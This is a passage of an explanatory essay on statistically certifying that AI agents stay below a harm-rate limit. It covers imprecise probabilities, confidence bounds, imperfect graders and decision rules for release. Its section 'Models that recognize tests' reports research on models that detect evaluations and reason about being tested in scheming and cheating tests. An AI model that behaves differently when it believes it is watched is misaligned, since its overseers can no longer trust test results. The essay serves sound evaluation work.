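Suppose the engineers put no bounds on the chance that the agent has the flaw, so their priors include every value from 0 to 1. No number of clean tasks can change a prior of exactly 0 or 1. Removing those two extremes doesn't help, because the remaining priors can still be arbitrarily close to 1. After 10,000 clean tasks, a prior that began with odds of about 4.5 billion to one in favor of the flaw still gives it a 90% chance, and more extreme priors end at 99% or 99.9%. The range for the flaw is therefore still 0 to 1 and the mean harm rate still goes up to 0.002, so the agent can never pass.

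The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that Levi discussed this problem in 1980 and that Walley was not much troubled by it. Walley thought that a set containing every prior was a fair model of complete ignorance, but that nobody should expect it to be useful in practice. Evidence can still change the bounds when the priors only come close to complete ignorance. The philosopher Susanna Rinard goes further and argues that such total ignorance is never a legitimate state of belief.

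The imprecise beta model is an example of Walley's compromise. Its range for the next task starts at 0 to 1 but narrows with evidence because *s* is fixed. If testers had to allow every value of *s*, (*k* + *s*)/(*n* + *s*) could be arbitrarily close to 1, and inertia would return. The class must therefore limit how strongly its priors can resist the data. Owhadi and Scovel (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, find a related conflict in a more general setting, where constraints strong enough to make the answers robust also make learning impossible, and relaxing them makes the answers fragile.

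Another reply is to change the updating rule and discard priors that made the evidence very unlikely. If the engineers drop every prior that gave 10,000 clean tasks less than a 5% chance, the largest remaining prior chance of the flaw is 95%, and updating on the clean tasks lowers it to about four in 100 million. This works well here, but the engineers must also justify the 5% cut-off, and the Stanford Encyclopedia treats the proposal as unfinished.

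A specification that requires testers to consider every possible prior therefore bans the system, whatever the evidence. The specification has to exclude some priors, and it should state which ones. Milder versions of this problem are easier to overlook. In the conservative method, for example, an assessor whose only beliefs concern a goal of 0.0001 can never establish a rate below 0.0001, however long the tests run. If the company later tightened its limit to 0.00005, more testing could not show that the agent met it without a new argument about the agent's design.

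### Dilation: information that widens the range

Learning something can widen a range, an effect that Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman analyzed in 1993. The philosopher Roger White later revived interest in it with a puzzle about a coin. In a version adapted to the office agent, someone who knows whether the agent has the flaw tosses a fair coin out of your sight. They tell you only whether the coin "matched", meaning that it landed heads and the agent has the flaw, or it landed tails and the agent doesn't.

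Let *x* be the chance of the flaw. The probability of heads and a match is *x*/2, and the probability of tails and a match is (1 − *x*)/2, so the probability of a match is 1/2. The probability of heads given a match is therefore

(*x*/2) / (1/2) = *x*.

If you know only that *x* lies between 0.1 and 0.9, hearing that there was a match changes your probability for heads from exactly 1/2 to a range of 0.1 to 0.9. Hearing that there was no match changes it to 1 − *x*, which has the same range. You therefore know in advance that your range will widen whichever you hear. If *x* could be anything from 0 to 1, so could your new probability for heads.

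White took this as a sign that something is wrong with imprecise probabilities, since your belief today should agree with the belief you know you will have tomorrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives two replies. First, the news is relevant unless *x* is exactly 1/2, even though it seems irrelevant. A match is good evidence of heads for anyone who thinks the flaw likely, and evidence of tails for anyone who thinks it unlikely. Second, the two possible results leave the same range but different credal sets. A distribution that gives heads 0.9 after a match gives it 0.1 after a mismatch, which the ranges alone don't show.

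The replies make dilation understandable, but it still has a practical drawback. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, with a single prior, free information never makes a decision worse on average. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, dilation undermines this result to some extent, although some philosophers think part of it survives.

Dilation could easily affect a real acceptance test. Suppose long experience has shown that the office agent does harm on 0.0009 of tasks, just within the limit. The company then installs a monitor that flags a fifth of all tasks, and nobody knows how the flags relate to harm. If the monitor flags every harmful task, the harm rate among flagged tasks is 0.0009/0.2, or 0.0045. If it flags no harmful tasks, the rate among unflagged tasks is 0.0009/0.8, or about 0.0011.

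| What the company knows about a task | Lower probability of harm | Upper probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| The monitor flagged it | 0 | 0.0045 |
| The monitor did not flag it | 0 | 0.0011 |

A task that was acceptable before the monitor looked at it is now unacceptable whatever the monitor reports, even though the agent is no more dangerous than before. The two upper values can't both be right, because they depend on opposite assumptions about the monitor. Under either assumption, the average over all tasks is still 0.0009.

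A specification should therefore state whether its limit applies to the average task or to each task given everything known about it. The company's limit of 0.001 applies to the average task, so the agent still complies. If the limit applied to each task, the company would have to check samples of flagged and unflagged tasks for harm to find out what the flags mean, which would narrow both ranges. A specification should not require every new piece of information to narrow the range, because the easiest way for testers to comply would be not to install the monitor.

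## How much testing shows that a model stays below a limit?

The company can also test its limit of 0.001 without choosing any priors. In the classical approach, it calculates how likely a hypothetical agent with a harm rate exactly at the limit would be to do at least as well in testing as the real agent did. If that chance is 5% or less, the real agent passes.

### From a limit to a number of tests

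An agent with a harm rate *p* gets through *n* independent tasks without harm with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a rate of 0.001, that is 37% over 1,000 tasks, and it first drops below 5% at 2,995 tasks. In general, a clean test needs

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), or roughly 3/*p*.

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. If the company wants to allow one harmful action during the test, it has to include the chance of exactly one:

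(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05.

| Limit per task | Tasks needed if none is harmful | Tasks needed if one is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | about 47,400 |
| 0.000001 | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |

An office that gives its agent 20,000 tasks a month could finish the smallest of these tests in less than a week, but testing for the limit of one in a million would take more than 12 years.

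Public safety tests are much smaller than this. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared eight test suites, the largest of which had 2,100 prompts. An agent with a harm rate of 0.001 would have a 12% chance of a clean record on that suite, and a 59% chance on AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 harmful requests. A clean record on AdvBench shows only that the rate is below about one in 174.

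For very strict limits, testing alone is impractical. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) estimates that certifying a failure rate of one in a billion takes about three billion clean runs, and proposes proving most of a program correct and testing only the rest. Similarly, if the company proved that the agent can do harm only when it shares a file, and exactly 1% of tasks involve sharing, the harm rate on those tasks could be as high as 10% without breaking the overall limit. Twenty-nine clean tests of file sharing would then be enough.

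### What 95% confidence means

The upper confidence bound is the highest harm rate at which testing would have at least a 5% chance of finding as few harmful actions as were observed, or fewer. A model passes if this bound is no higher than the limit. Of the two vendors from earlier, the one with one harmful action in 1,000 tasks has a bound of about 0.0047, and the one with 100 in 100,000 has a bound of about 0.0012, so neither passes.

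These are one-sided bounds. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided version of the same method (Clopper and Pearson, 1934). The two-sided version splits the 5% equally between the two ends of the interval, so a clean test for a limit of 0.001 needs 3,688 tasks instead of 2,995. A specification should therefore state which version it uses.

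The 95% means that an agent above the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It is not the probability that an agent that passed is below the limit. Suppose vendors submit 1,000 agents, of which 900 have a harm rate just above 0.001 and 100 have a rate of 0.0001. If each agent takes the test of 2,995 tasks, about 45 of the 900 agents above the limit and 74 of the 100 below it will pass. About 38% of the agents that passed are then above the limit.

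A Bayesian range describes the agent itself, but it depends on prior beliefs. Kaur calculates how far a clean test should shift those beliefs. For someone deciding between rates of 0.001 and 0.0005, it takes 1,386 clean tests to halve the odds of the higher rate and 4,602 to cut them to a tenth. The 2,995 clean tests that give 95% confidence cut those odds only to about a quarter.

The two approaches can still produce the same number. After *k* harmful actions in *n* tasks, the upper confidence bound is the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters *k* + 1 and *n* − *k*, as *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) writes it. This distribution is also the posterior from the most pessimistic prior in the imprecise beta model with *s* = 1. Anyone who accepts that class of priors can therefore read the confidence bound as a worst-case Bayesian bound,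 but people who have seen many bad agents pass should not read it that way.

### Two errors and three verdicts

A test can pass a bad agent or fail a good one, and the 5% figure limits only the chance of the first error. An agent with a harm rate of 0.0005, half the limit, has a 22% chance of completing 2,995 tasks without a harmful action. To raise that agent's chance of passing to 95% while keeping the chance at 5% for an agent at the limit, the company would need to run about 31,400 tasks and allow up to 22 harmful actions.

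If the only verdicts are pass and fail, the company has to count an inconclusive result as one or the other. It can avoid this by adding a third verdict, "undecided". The company accepts the agent if the upper confidence bound is at or below the limit, rejects it if the corresponding lower bound is above the limit, and otherwise leaves the question undecided. With 3,000 tasks, it accepts the agent if there are no harmful actions and rejects it if there are seven or more. With 30,000 tasks, it accepts the agent if there are at most 20 harmful actions and rejects it if there are 40 or more.

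| True harm rate | Tasks | Accept | Undecided | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 3,000 | 22% | 78% | under 1% |
| 0.001 | 3,000 | 5% | 92% | 3% |
| 0.002 | 3,000 | under 1% | 60% | 39% |
| 0.0005 | 30,000 | 92% | 8% | under 1% |
| 0.002 | 30,000 | under 1% | under 1% | over 99% |

If the company stopped testing after 3,000 tasks and counted "undecided" as a failure, it would reject most agents that are twice as safe as it requires. If it instead counted "undecided" as a pass, it would approve about 61% of agents that are twice as dangerous as it allows.

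Tests of good systems are sometimes inconclusive. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models that answer a question only when they are confident enough and otherwise pass it to a person. With a 20% limit on wrong answers, three combinations of model and question set were certified, and one of them turned out to be wrong only 8.1% of the time. With a 10% limit, none were certified. The paper treats the refusal to certify as useful information, which seems right, since the developer then knows to collect more data.

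More data helps least when the agent is close to the limit. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies controllers for simulated robots, finds that the number of trials needed grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit, and recommends adding trials only while certification still looks achievable. But testers who keep checking the results and stop when they look good can break the 5% guarantee. For example, testers might pass an agent if it takes no harmful actions in 2,995 tasks, but if it takes one, extend the test to 4,742 tasks and pass it if it takes no more. An agent at the limit would then have a 7.6% chance of passing. Testers can fix the extension rule in advance and account for it, or use a sequential test, which stays valid however often they check.

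### When nobody knows the mix of uses

More testing can't settle every undecided case. Suppose the company has tested the office agent so thoroughly that it knows the harm rate is 0.0005 on ordinary prompts and 0.02 on unusual ones. It knows only that unusual prompts will make up between 1% and 10% of use. If *w* is their share, the overall harm rate is

0.0005 × (1 − *w*) + 0.02 × *w*.

This is about 0.0007 when *w* is 1% and about 0.0025 when *w* is 10%. The agent meets the limit if unusual prompts make up less than about 2.6% of use. Another million tests of either kind would not change the range.

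A single pooled test would hide the problem. If unusual prompts made up 1% of the test set, 100,000 tasks would produce about 70 harmful actions and an upper bound of about 0.00085 on the harm rate. The agent would pass, then exceed the limit in any office where unusual prompts were common. Kaur points out that a clean test on one mix of prompts puts no upper bound on the harm rate under another mix, unless we know something about how the two are related.

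The company needs to know how often requests are unusual. It could draw 1,000 real requests at random and have someone sort them into ordinary and unusual, without running the agent. If 15 were unusual, the upper confidence bound on the share of unusual requests would be about 2.3%, and the agent would pass. The company could also send unusual requests to a person, or ask the vendor to reduce the harm rate on them to 0.0055, which would keep the agent within the limit even if 10% of requests were unusual.

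Once testers know the mix of tasks in real use, their test doesn't have to match it. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets testers concentrate on whichever tasks they like, then weight each result by that kind of task's share of real use divided by its share of the test. If unusual prompts are 2% of use and half of the test, each result on an unusual prompt has a weight of 0.04. The method requires these ratios to be known and bounded, so it can't help a company that is still guessing whether unusual prompts are 1% or 10% of use.

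A guarantee can also cover a whole family of mixes. *Distributionally Robust Statistical Verification with Imprecise Neural Networks* (Dutta, Caprio and colleagues, 2024) gives such guarantees for ten simulated physical systems, such as walking robots. Its family contains every mixture of a tested distribution with a fixed share of any other distribution, like the contamination classes in the previous section. For the office agent, a family covering every share up to 10% would give an upper probability of harm of 0.0025, so the company would have to reject the agent or restrict its use.

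Even a measured mix can go out of date. In the ChatGPT data that Williams and colleagues studied, rates of misbehavior often varied more during one model's deployment than they changed from that model to the next. (Changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this.)

### What counts as one test

The sample sizes above assume independent tasks, but test sets often contain many versions of the same prompt. If an agent handles one version safely, it will probably handle the others safely too, so they add less evidence than new prompts would. A standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of versions of each prompt and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 versions and a correlation of 0.1, a set of 2,995 prompts provides about as much evidence as 880 independent ones. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide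 and recommends modeling the correlation to calculate the actual bound.

As an example of a small test set, Kaur cites the AI company Anthropic's report that its model Claude 2 gave a response worse than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. The 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic drew five responses to each prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were bad. The interval therefore doesn't estimate the share of responses that are bad, which is what matters to users.

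Tests of agents are smaller still, because each task takes longer. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) ran 15 models five times on each of 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks. It also reworded the instructions five ways, made tools fail 20% of the time and changed the format of the tools' data. Reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run, and many handled tool failures better than reworded instructions.

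The newest models broke the customer service rules least often. Their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare, severe failures. Their test is far too small to check a limit of 0.001. Even if all 130 customer service runs had been independent and free of violations, the upper confidence bound on the violation rate would have been 0.023.

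For dangerous tasks with many stages, evaluators sometimes test each stage separately, starting the agent from a prepared position. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate what evaluators can conclude if the agent never succeeds in these tests. Suppose a task has four stages and the agent fails all ten attempts at each. If every failure in real use sends the agent back to the start, evaluators can be 97.5% confident that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same limit holds for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent does no better in real use than it did from the prepared positions, which the test can't check.

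### Experiments on language models

Nazeri and colleagues calculated upper and lower bounds on the probability of a harmful answer to a single prompt. For the upper bound, they drew answers at random and applied the Clopper–Pearson formula. For the lower bound, they searched the tree of possible answers, following the branches most likely to turn harmful, and added up the probabilities of the harmful answers they found. This bound is certain because any harmful answers the search missed could only raise the total.

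Each method had a budget of about 1,000 tokens. For one request about explosives to Llama 3.2 3B, the random answers were all harmless and gave a range of 0 to 0.049 for the probability of a harmful answer. The search raised the lower end to about 0.0000006, which proved that the model can give a harmful answer. But a lower bound can only justify rejecting a model, and the limit of 0.001 is well inside the range, so these tests don't show whether the model stays below it.

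*Lumos* (2025) certifies bounds on the probability of a *safe* answer when prompts come with randomly chosen jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get around safety training. For Qwen3-4B, three of ten prompts had an upper bound of about 0.21. The other seven had lower bounds between 0.54 and 0.79 and upper bounds of 1. If 99.9% of answers had to be safe, the model would fail on the first three prompts, and the results for the other seven would be inconclusive.

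In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used small tests to predict how a model would behave on many more prompts. They estimated the probability of a harmful output for each of up to 1,000 prompts, then predicted the highest probability among as many as 90,000. When plotted as −log(−log *p*), the highest probabilities rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so the researchers fitted a line to the top ten and extended it.

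The method was tested on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the probabilities, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. The first method is accurate enough to warn a developer that a rare failure is coming, but not to certify a limit, since the true value could easily be 0.005 when the forecast is 0.0005. It also gives a single number without a range, and assumes that future prompts resemble the tested ones.

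Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed to estimate each prompt's probability of a harmful answer by a factor of 10 to 20. They alter a copy of the model so that it produces harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by its probability under the original divided by its probability under the copy, so that answers the copy produces too often count for less. With this method, 500 samples can be enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. Nazeri and colleagues object that such estimates come without guarantees. If the altered copy rarely produces some kind of harm that the original does produce, a small sample will probably miss it.

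### Graders that make mistakes

People can't read millions of answers, so most of these experiments used another model or a list of forbidden words to decide which were harmful. However accurate those judgments are, the failure rate also depends on how harm is defined. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports failure rates for 9,000 answers per model under three definitions, and a limit of 0.001 would mean something different under each: harmful answers only, harmful answers plus anything that isn't a refusal, and both of those plus gibberish.

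A grader that misses harmful actions makes an agent look safer than it is. If the grader misses 30% of them, 2,995 tasks without an alarm show only that the harm rate is below about 0.0014. To show that the rate is below 0.001, the company needs 4,279 tasks without an alarm. False alarms make an agent look more harmful. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless task in 500 would raise about 60 alarms in 30,000 tasks, enough for the company to reject an agent that never does harm.

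False alarms are easy to correct because a person can review every flagged task. Missed harm takes more work to find because it is somewhere among thousands of unflagged tasks. To show that no more than one in 2,000 of those is harmful, someone would have to check 5,990 of them and find no harmful ones.

Testers can instead measure the grader on examples already known to be harmful. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* applies the Clopper–Pearson bound to the rate at which a model acting as judge misses attacks. If a judge misses 10 of 100 known attacks, its true miss rate could be as high as about 16%. The company would then rely on two bounds, one for the judge and one for the agent. If each has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 10%.

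Uncertainty about the grader widens the range just as uncertainty about the mix does. Suppose a grader checks 100,000 tasks, and a person reviewing its flags confirms harmful actions in 60 of them. With a perfect grader, the best estimate would be 0.0006. If the grader catches somewhere between 50% and 90% of harmful actions, the estimate is anywhere from 0.00067 to 0.0012, and grading more tasks in the same way won't narrow that range. If nobody has checked what the grader misses, the results give no upper bound.

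Li and colleagues measured how much human work a cheap automated grader can save. They used about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, and tested until the chance of seeing a new kind of failure in the next session was provably below 10%. With perfect labels, this took 3,045 sessions on average. When the grader labelled every session and people checked a random sample, only 896 sessions needed human labels, but the test took 8,943 sessions in all. Another method, which had people label sessions when the grader was unsure, saved no human work, as it took 3,297 human labels and 6,291 sessions.

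The answer key can be wrong too. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 customer service tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. The agents looked much better at judging their own chances of success on those 26 tasks than on the full set. On the full set, an agent that was confident and right could lose marks for overconfidence.

### Models that recognize tests

All of these bounds assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts of its own work came from a test or from real users. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each kind of standard test and 5.4% of those from real use. Tests were often recognisable by their format, for example a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

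A model that can recognize a test may not behave differently because of it. But in tests for scheming and cheating, the model's written reasoning included mentions of being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use. To be safe, a company could assume that its agent always behaves well when it recognizes a test, and not count those tests as evidence. If the agent passed all 2,995 tests but recognized 99% of them, only about 30 would count, and the upper confidence bound would rise from 0.001 to about 0.095.

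Tests built from real conversations are much harder for a model to recognize. When Williams and colleagues had the model continue real ChatGPT conversations, it took them for tests at most 2.6 times as often as it took real use for a test, so at most about 14% of the time. Excluding 14% of 2,995 clean tests would raise the bound only to about 0.0012.

An office agent is harder to test this way because it needs email and files that respond realistically. Williams and colleagues worked on a similar problem with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, using another model to simulate the tools. A model shown a real session and a simulated one side by side picked the simulated one as real 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the model simulating the tools had the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only network access.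 OpenAI could supply all of these for its own staff, but a vendor testing an agent for a new customer usually couldn't.

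## How should one decide when the range includes both acceptable and unacceptable values?

An acceptance limit is enough to decide whether to accept an agent only when the estimated range lies wholly on one side of the limit. When the range crosses the limit, the company still has to decide what to do with the agent. It usually has options besides accepting or rejecting the agent, such as trying it with a few customers or having people review its work. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing with a set of probabilities, but the rules often lead to different choices.

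### Four ways to release an agent

Suppose a vendor of office agents estimates, from the available evidence, that the probability *p* of a serious incident in the next month is between 0.001 and 0.02. A full release earns 10 units in a month without an incident and loses 1,000 in a month with one, so its expected value is 10(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*, or 10 − 1,010*p*. A pilot with fewer customers or a release in which people review the agent's work earns less but limits the damage.

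| Option | Expected value | If *p* = 0.001 | If *p* = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 10 − 1,010*p* | 8.99 | −10.20 |
| Pilot | 7.4 − 450*p* | 6.95 | −1.60 |
| Release with human review | 6 − 100.6*p* | 5.90 | 3.99 |
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the vendor knew *p*, it could choose the option with the highest expected value, which is full release when *p* is below about 0.0044 and release with review when *p* is above that. The pilot is never the best option, though it comes closest when *p* is about 0.0044, where its expected value is 5.42 and that of the other two is 5.56.

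Estimates of 0.004 and 0.005 would therefore lead to different decisions, even though the evidence allows both. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) raises this objection to maximizing expected value with a number picked arbitrarily from a range.

### Rules that pick one option

The Γ-maximin rule is to choose the option whose lower expected value is highest. (Γ, the Greek letter gamma, is a statisticians' symbol for a class of priors.) Here that option is release with review, whose expected value is at least 3.99. The Γ-maximax rule is to choose the option whose upper expected value is highest, which here is full release, at 8.99.

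The Hurwicz rule takes a weighted average of each option's best and worst expected values and picks the option with the highest average. The vendor has to choose the weight. Full release has the highest average if the best case gets a weight above 0.82, and release with review does otherwise.

An option's regret at a given probability is how much less it is worth than the best available option. At *p* = 0.001, for example, full release is best and the pilot's regret is 2.04. Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest regret across the range is smallest. In this example, each option's regret is largest at one end of the range.

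| Option | Regret if *p* = 0.001 | Regret if *p* = 0.02 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 0 | 14.19 | 14.19 |
| Pilot | 2.04 | 5.59 | 5.59 |
| Release with human review | 3.09 | 0 | 3.09 |
| No release | 8.99 | 3.99 | 8.99 |

The rule picks release with review, but adding an option that nobody would take can change its choice. A manager who wanted a pilot could therefore get one by proposing a reckless plan. Suppose someone proposes a worldwide launch worth 15 − 3,000*p*, which is 12 at the lower end of the range and −45 at the upper end. Its largest regret is 49, so the rule rejects it. Yet it raises the largest regret of release with review to 6.10 and leaves the pilot's at 5.59, so the rule now picks the pilot.

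Γ-maximin avoids this problem because it scores each option independently of the others. In this example, though, every kind of release gets worse as *p* rises, so the rule gives the same answer as assuming the single value 0.02 for *p*. The two methods give different answers when different options do worst at different probabilities, as in the bets below.

### Rules that can leave several options

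Three other rules remove the options that are clearly worse and may leave more than one:

- Interval dominance removes an option if its upper expected value is below the lower expected value of some other option.
- Maximality, which Walley favored, removes an option if some other option has a higher expected value under every distribution in the credal set.
- E-admissibility, which Levi proposed, keeps an option only if it has the highest expected value under at least one distribution in the set.

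All three rules remove "no release", since release with review is worth at least 3.99 whatever *p* is. Interval dominance keeps the other three options because their value ranges overlap. Maximality also keeps all three. It keeps the pilot because neither of the other two is better at every *p* in the range. Full release is better than the pilot only when *p* is below about 0.0046, and release with review is better only when *p* is above about 0.0040. E-admissibility removes the pilot because it is never the best option, which leaves full release and release with review.

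Every E-admissible option is maximal, and every maximal option survives interval dominance. In an example from Troffaes, each of the three rules keeps a different set of bets. A coin has a probability of heads between 0.28 and 0.70, and you may choose one of six bets.

| Bet | Pays on heads | Pays on tails | Range of expected values | Rules that keep it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 | All three |
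| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 | All three |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 | All three |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 | None |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | Interval dominance, maximality |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 | Interval dominance |

Interval dominance does not rule out bet 6, because its range overlaps with the others, even though bet 1 is better at every probability of heads that the evidence allows. The rule compares the worst case of one option with the best case of another, and those cases can assume different probabilities of heads. For the same reason, the vendor would need more testing under interval dominance, where full release becomes the only option left once the upper end of the range falls below 0.0030, than under maximality, where the threshold is 0.0044. However, interval dominance is easy to compute because it needs only two numbers per option.

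Γ-maximin and minimax regret both select bet 5, even though no probability of heads makes it the best bet. The main disagreement between E-admissibility and the other rules is whether such a hedge is reasonable. Whatever the probability of heads, someone who takes bet 5 gives up a little expected payoff in exchange for a sure payment. If the payoffs already measure everything that person cares about, it is hard to see what the certainty adds. A defender of Γ-maximin would answer that the person doesn't know which of the other bets is better.

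### What comparing pairs can miss

Maximality compares options two at a time, whereas E-admissibility compares each option with all the others at once. Neither full release nor release with review beats the pilot across the whole range, but at each value of *p* at least one of them does. If the vendor releases fully with probability 0.38 and with review otherwise, the expected value is about 7.52 − 446*p*, which is more than the pilot's at every *p*. A vendor who didn't want to leave the decision to chance could get the same expected value by releasing fully to 38% of customers and with review to the rest, provided that earnings and damage both scale with the number of customers.

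Walley proved that maximality and E-admissibility agree when all such mixtures are available and the set of distributions is closed. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues show in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that they can disagree when the set isn't closed. In their example, one of three options would tie for best under only one distribution, which lies on a part of the boundary that the set excludes. The option is not best under any distribution in the set, so it is not E-admissible. But no mixture of the other two options beats it under every distribution in the set, so it is still maximal.

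Γ-maximin is even less sensitive. Suppose a bet pays 1 with a probability that can be arbitrarily close to 0.4 but must be above it. The bet is better than a sure payment of 0.4 under every distribution in the set, yet the two are equal under Γ-maximin. A specification that required a harm rate "below 0.001" instead of "at most 0.001" would also define a set that excludes its boundary. No test could detect the difference between those two requirements, so it matters much less to a company than remembering to consider mixtures.

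### The price of caution

The usual criticism of Γ-maximin is that it is too conservative, because it depends only on the worst case. If a full release earned 20 units in a good month instead of 10, it would be worth up to 18.98 but still −0.40 in the worst case, so a vendor following the rule would still choose release with review. The rule is also very sensitive to the upper end of the range. If the vendor had stopped testing early and could say only that *p* was at most 0.06, release with review would be worth slightly less than zero in the worst case, and under the rule the vendor would not release the agent at all.

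Γ-maximin can also make people pay to avoid information. In the earlier example of dilation, an agent's harm rate was exactly 0.0009, but its upper probability of harm rose to 0.0045 when a monitor flagged a task and to 0.0011 when it didn't. Suppose letting the agent do a task is worth 1 − 1,000*h*, where *h* is the probability of harm, and giving the task to a person is worth 0. Before anyone checks the monitor, using the agent is worth 0.1 per task. Afterwards, its worst case is −3.5 if there is a flag and about −0.1 if there isn't, so a company following the rule would give every task to a person. If the company anticipated this, it would pay up to 0.1 per task to avoid checking the monitor.

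The example also shows that a company following Γ-maximin can abandon its own plan. If it chooses a complete plan in advance, it will use the agent and ignore the flags, which is worth 0.1 for certain. Once it has seen whether there is a flag, it will do something else under the same rule.

Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Normal Form Backward Induction for Decision Trees with Coherent Lower Previsions*, study when this kind of conflict arises. One can solve a problem with several stages by listing every complete plan and applying the decision rule once, or by backward induction, which starts with the last decisions, drops the choices the rule rejects there, and works back to the first. They prove that the two methods always give the same plans for maximality and E-admissibility, but not for Γ-maximin or interval dominance.

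Suppose a walker in the Lake District can take a waterproof and can buy a newspaper for its weather forecast. With precise probabilities, the newspaper is worth up to 1.2 units. Now allow for a 10% chance that those probabilities are completely wrong. If the newspaper's price is 0.5 units, the only plan maximality permits is to buy it and follow its advice. So someone with imprecise probabilities can still have good reason to pay for information.

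### Elga's two bets

Elga's argument against imprecise probabilities, mentioned briefly in an earlier section, is also about decisions made in sequence. Suppose someone offers you two bets, one straight after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if it rains tomorrow and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains tomorrow and loses $10 if it doesn't.

You know in advance that both offers are coming, you will learn nothing about the weather in between, and you care only about money. Taking both bets wins $5 whether or not it rains. People with a precise probability of rain will take A if that probability is below 60% and B if it is above 40%, so they always take at least one. But suppose your probability runs from 10% to 80%. The expected value of A runs from −$5 to $12.50, and that of B from −$7.50 to $10. Maximality and E-admissibility let you refuse each bet when it is offered, so you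 may refuse both and give up a guaranteed $5. Elga thinks that no perfectly rational person would do this, and concludes that perfectly rational people have precise probabilities.

Elga considers several solutions and rejects them all. You could bet as if your probability were the midpoint of the range, 45%. But if the evidence doesn't justify an exact probability, it is odd for it to justify exact betting odds. You could narrow your range to fit what you have done, so that refusing A leaves you with a probability of at least 60% and makes you accept B. But then putting on a rain poncho would make you confident of rain. Or you could plan to take B if you refuse A. Elga objects that B pays the same whether or not you were offered A first, so if you care only about money, an earlier plan gives you no reason to choose differently.

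Several philosophers replied that Γ-maximin escapes the argument if the person applying it looks ahead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the point to Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich, and to Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*. If you take A, you will also take B, because $5 for certain is better than a worst case of −$5. If you refuse A, you will also refuse B, because its worst case is −$7.50, and you will end up with nothing. So you take A. Elga's *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012) accepts this but notes that the rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information.

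Others deny that refusing both bets is irrational. Levi held that nobody has to optimize with the same distribution in two separate choices. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions, and they defend rules that permit but don't require refusing both bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that people who can't rank two very different goods face the same trouble with sequences of choices, yet few would conclude that all goods must be comparable.

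Whatever one thinks of ideally rational people, a company can solve the problem more simply by applying maximality to complete plans. This rules out refusing both bets, because taking both is worth $5 more under every distribution. The company then only has to stick to its plan. Elga's objection to planning has less force here, because a written policy is meant to bind later decisions, and breaking it has consequences with auditors and customers that the bettor in the example doesn't face.

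### Choosing a default

A rule that leaves several options doesn't determine which one to choose, and the philosopher Jon Williamson complains that imprecise probabilities therefore lead to paralysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that the theory is attractive partly because it can represent options as incomparable. That is a fair defense of the theory as an account of belief, but the vendor still has to decide whether to release the agent. Its specification therefore needs a default option for when the rule leaves more than one.

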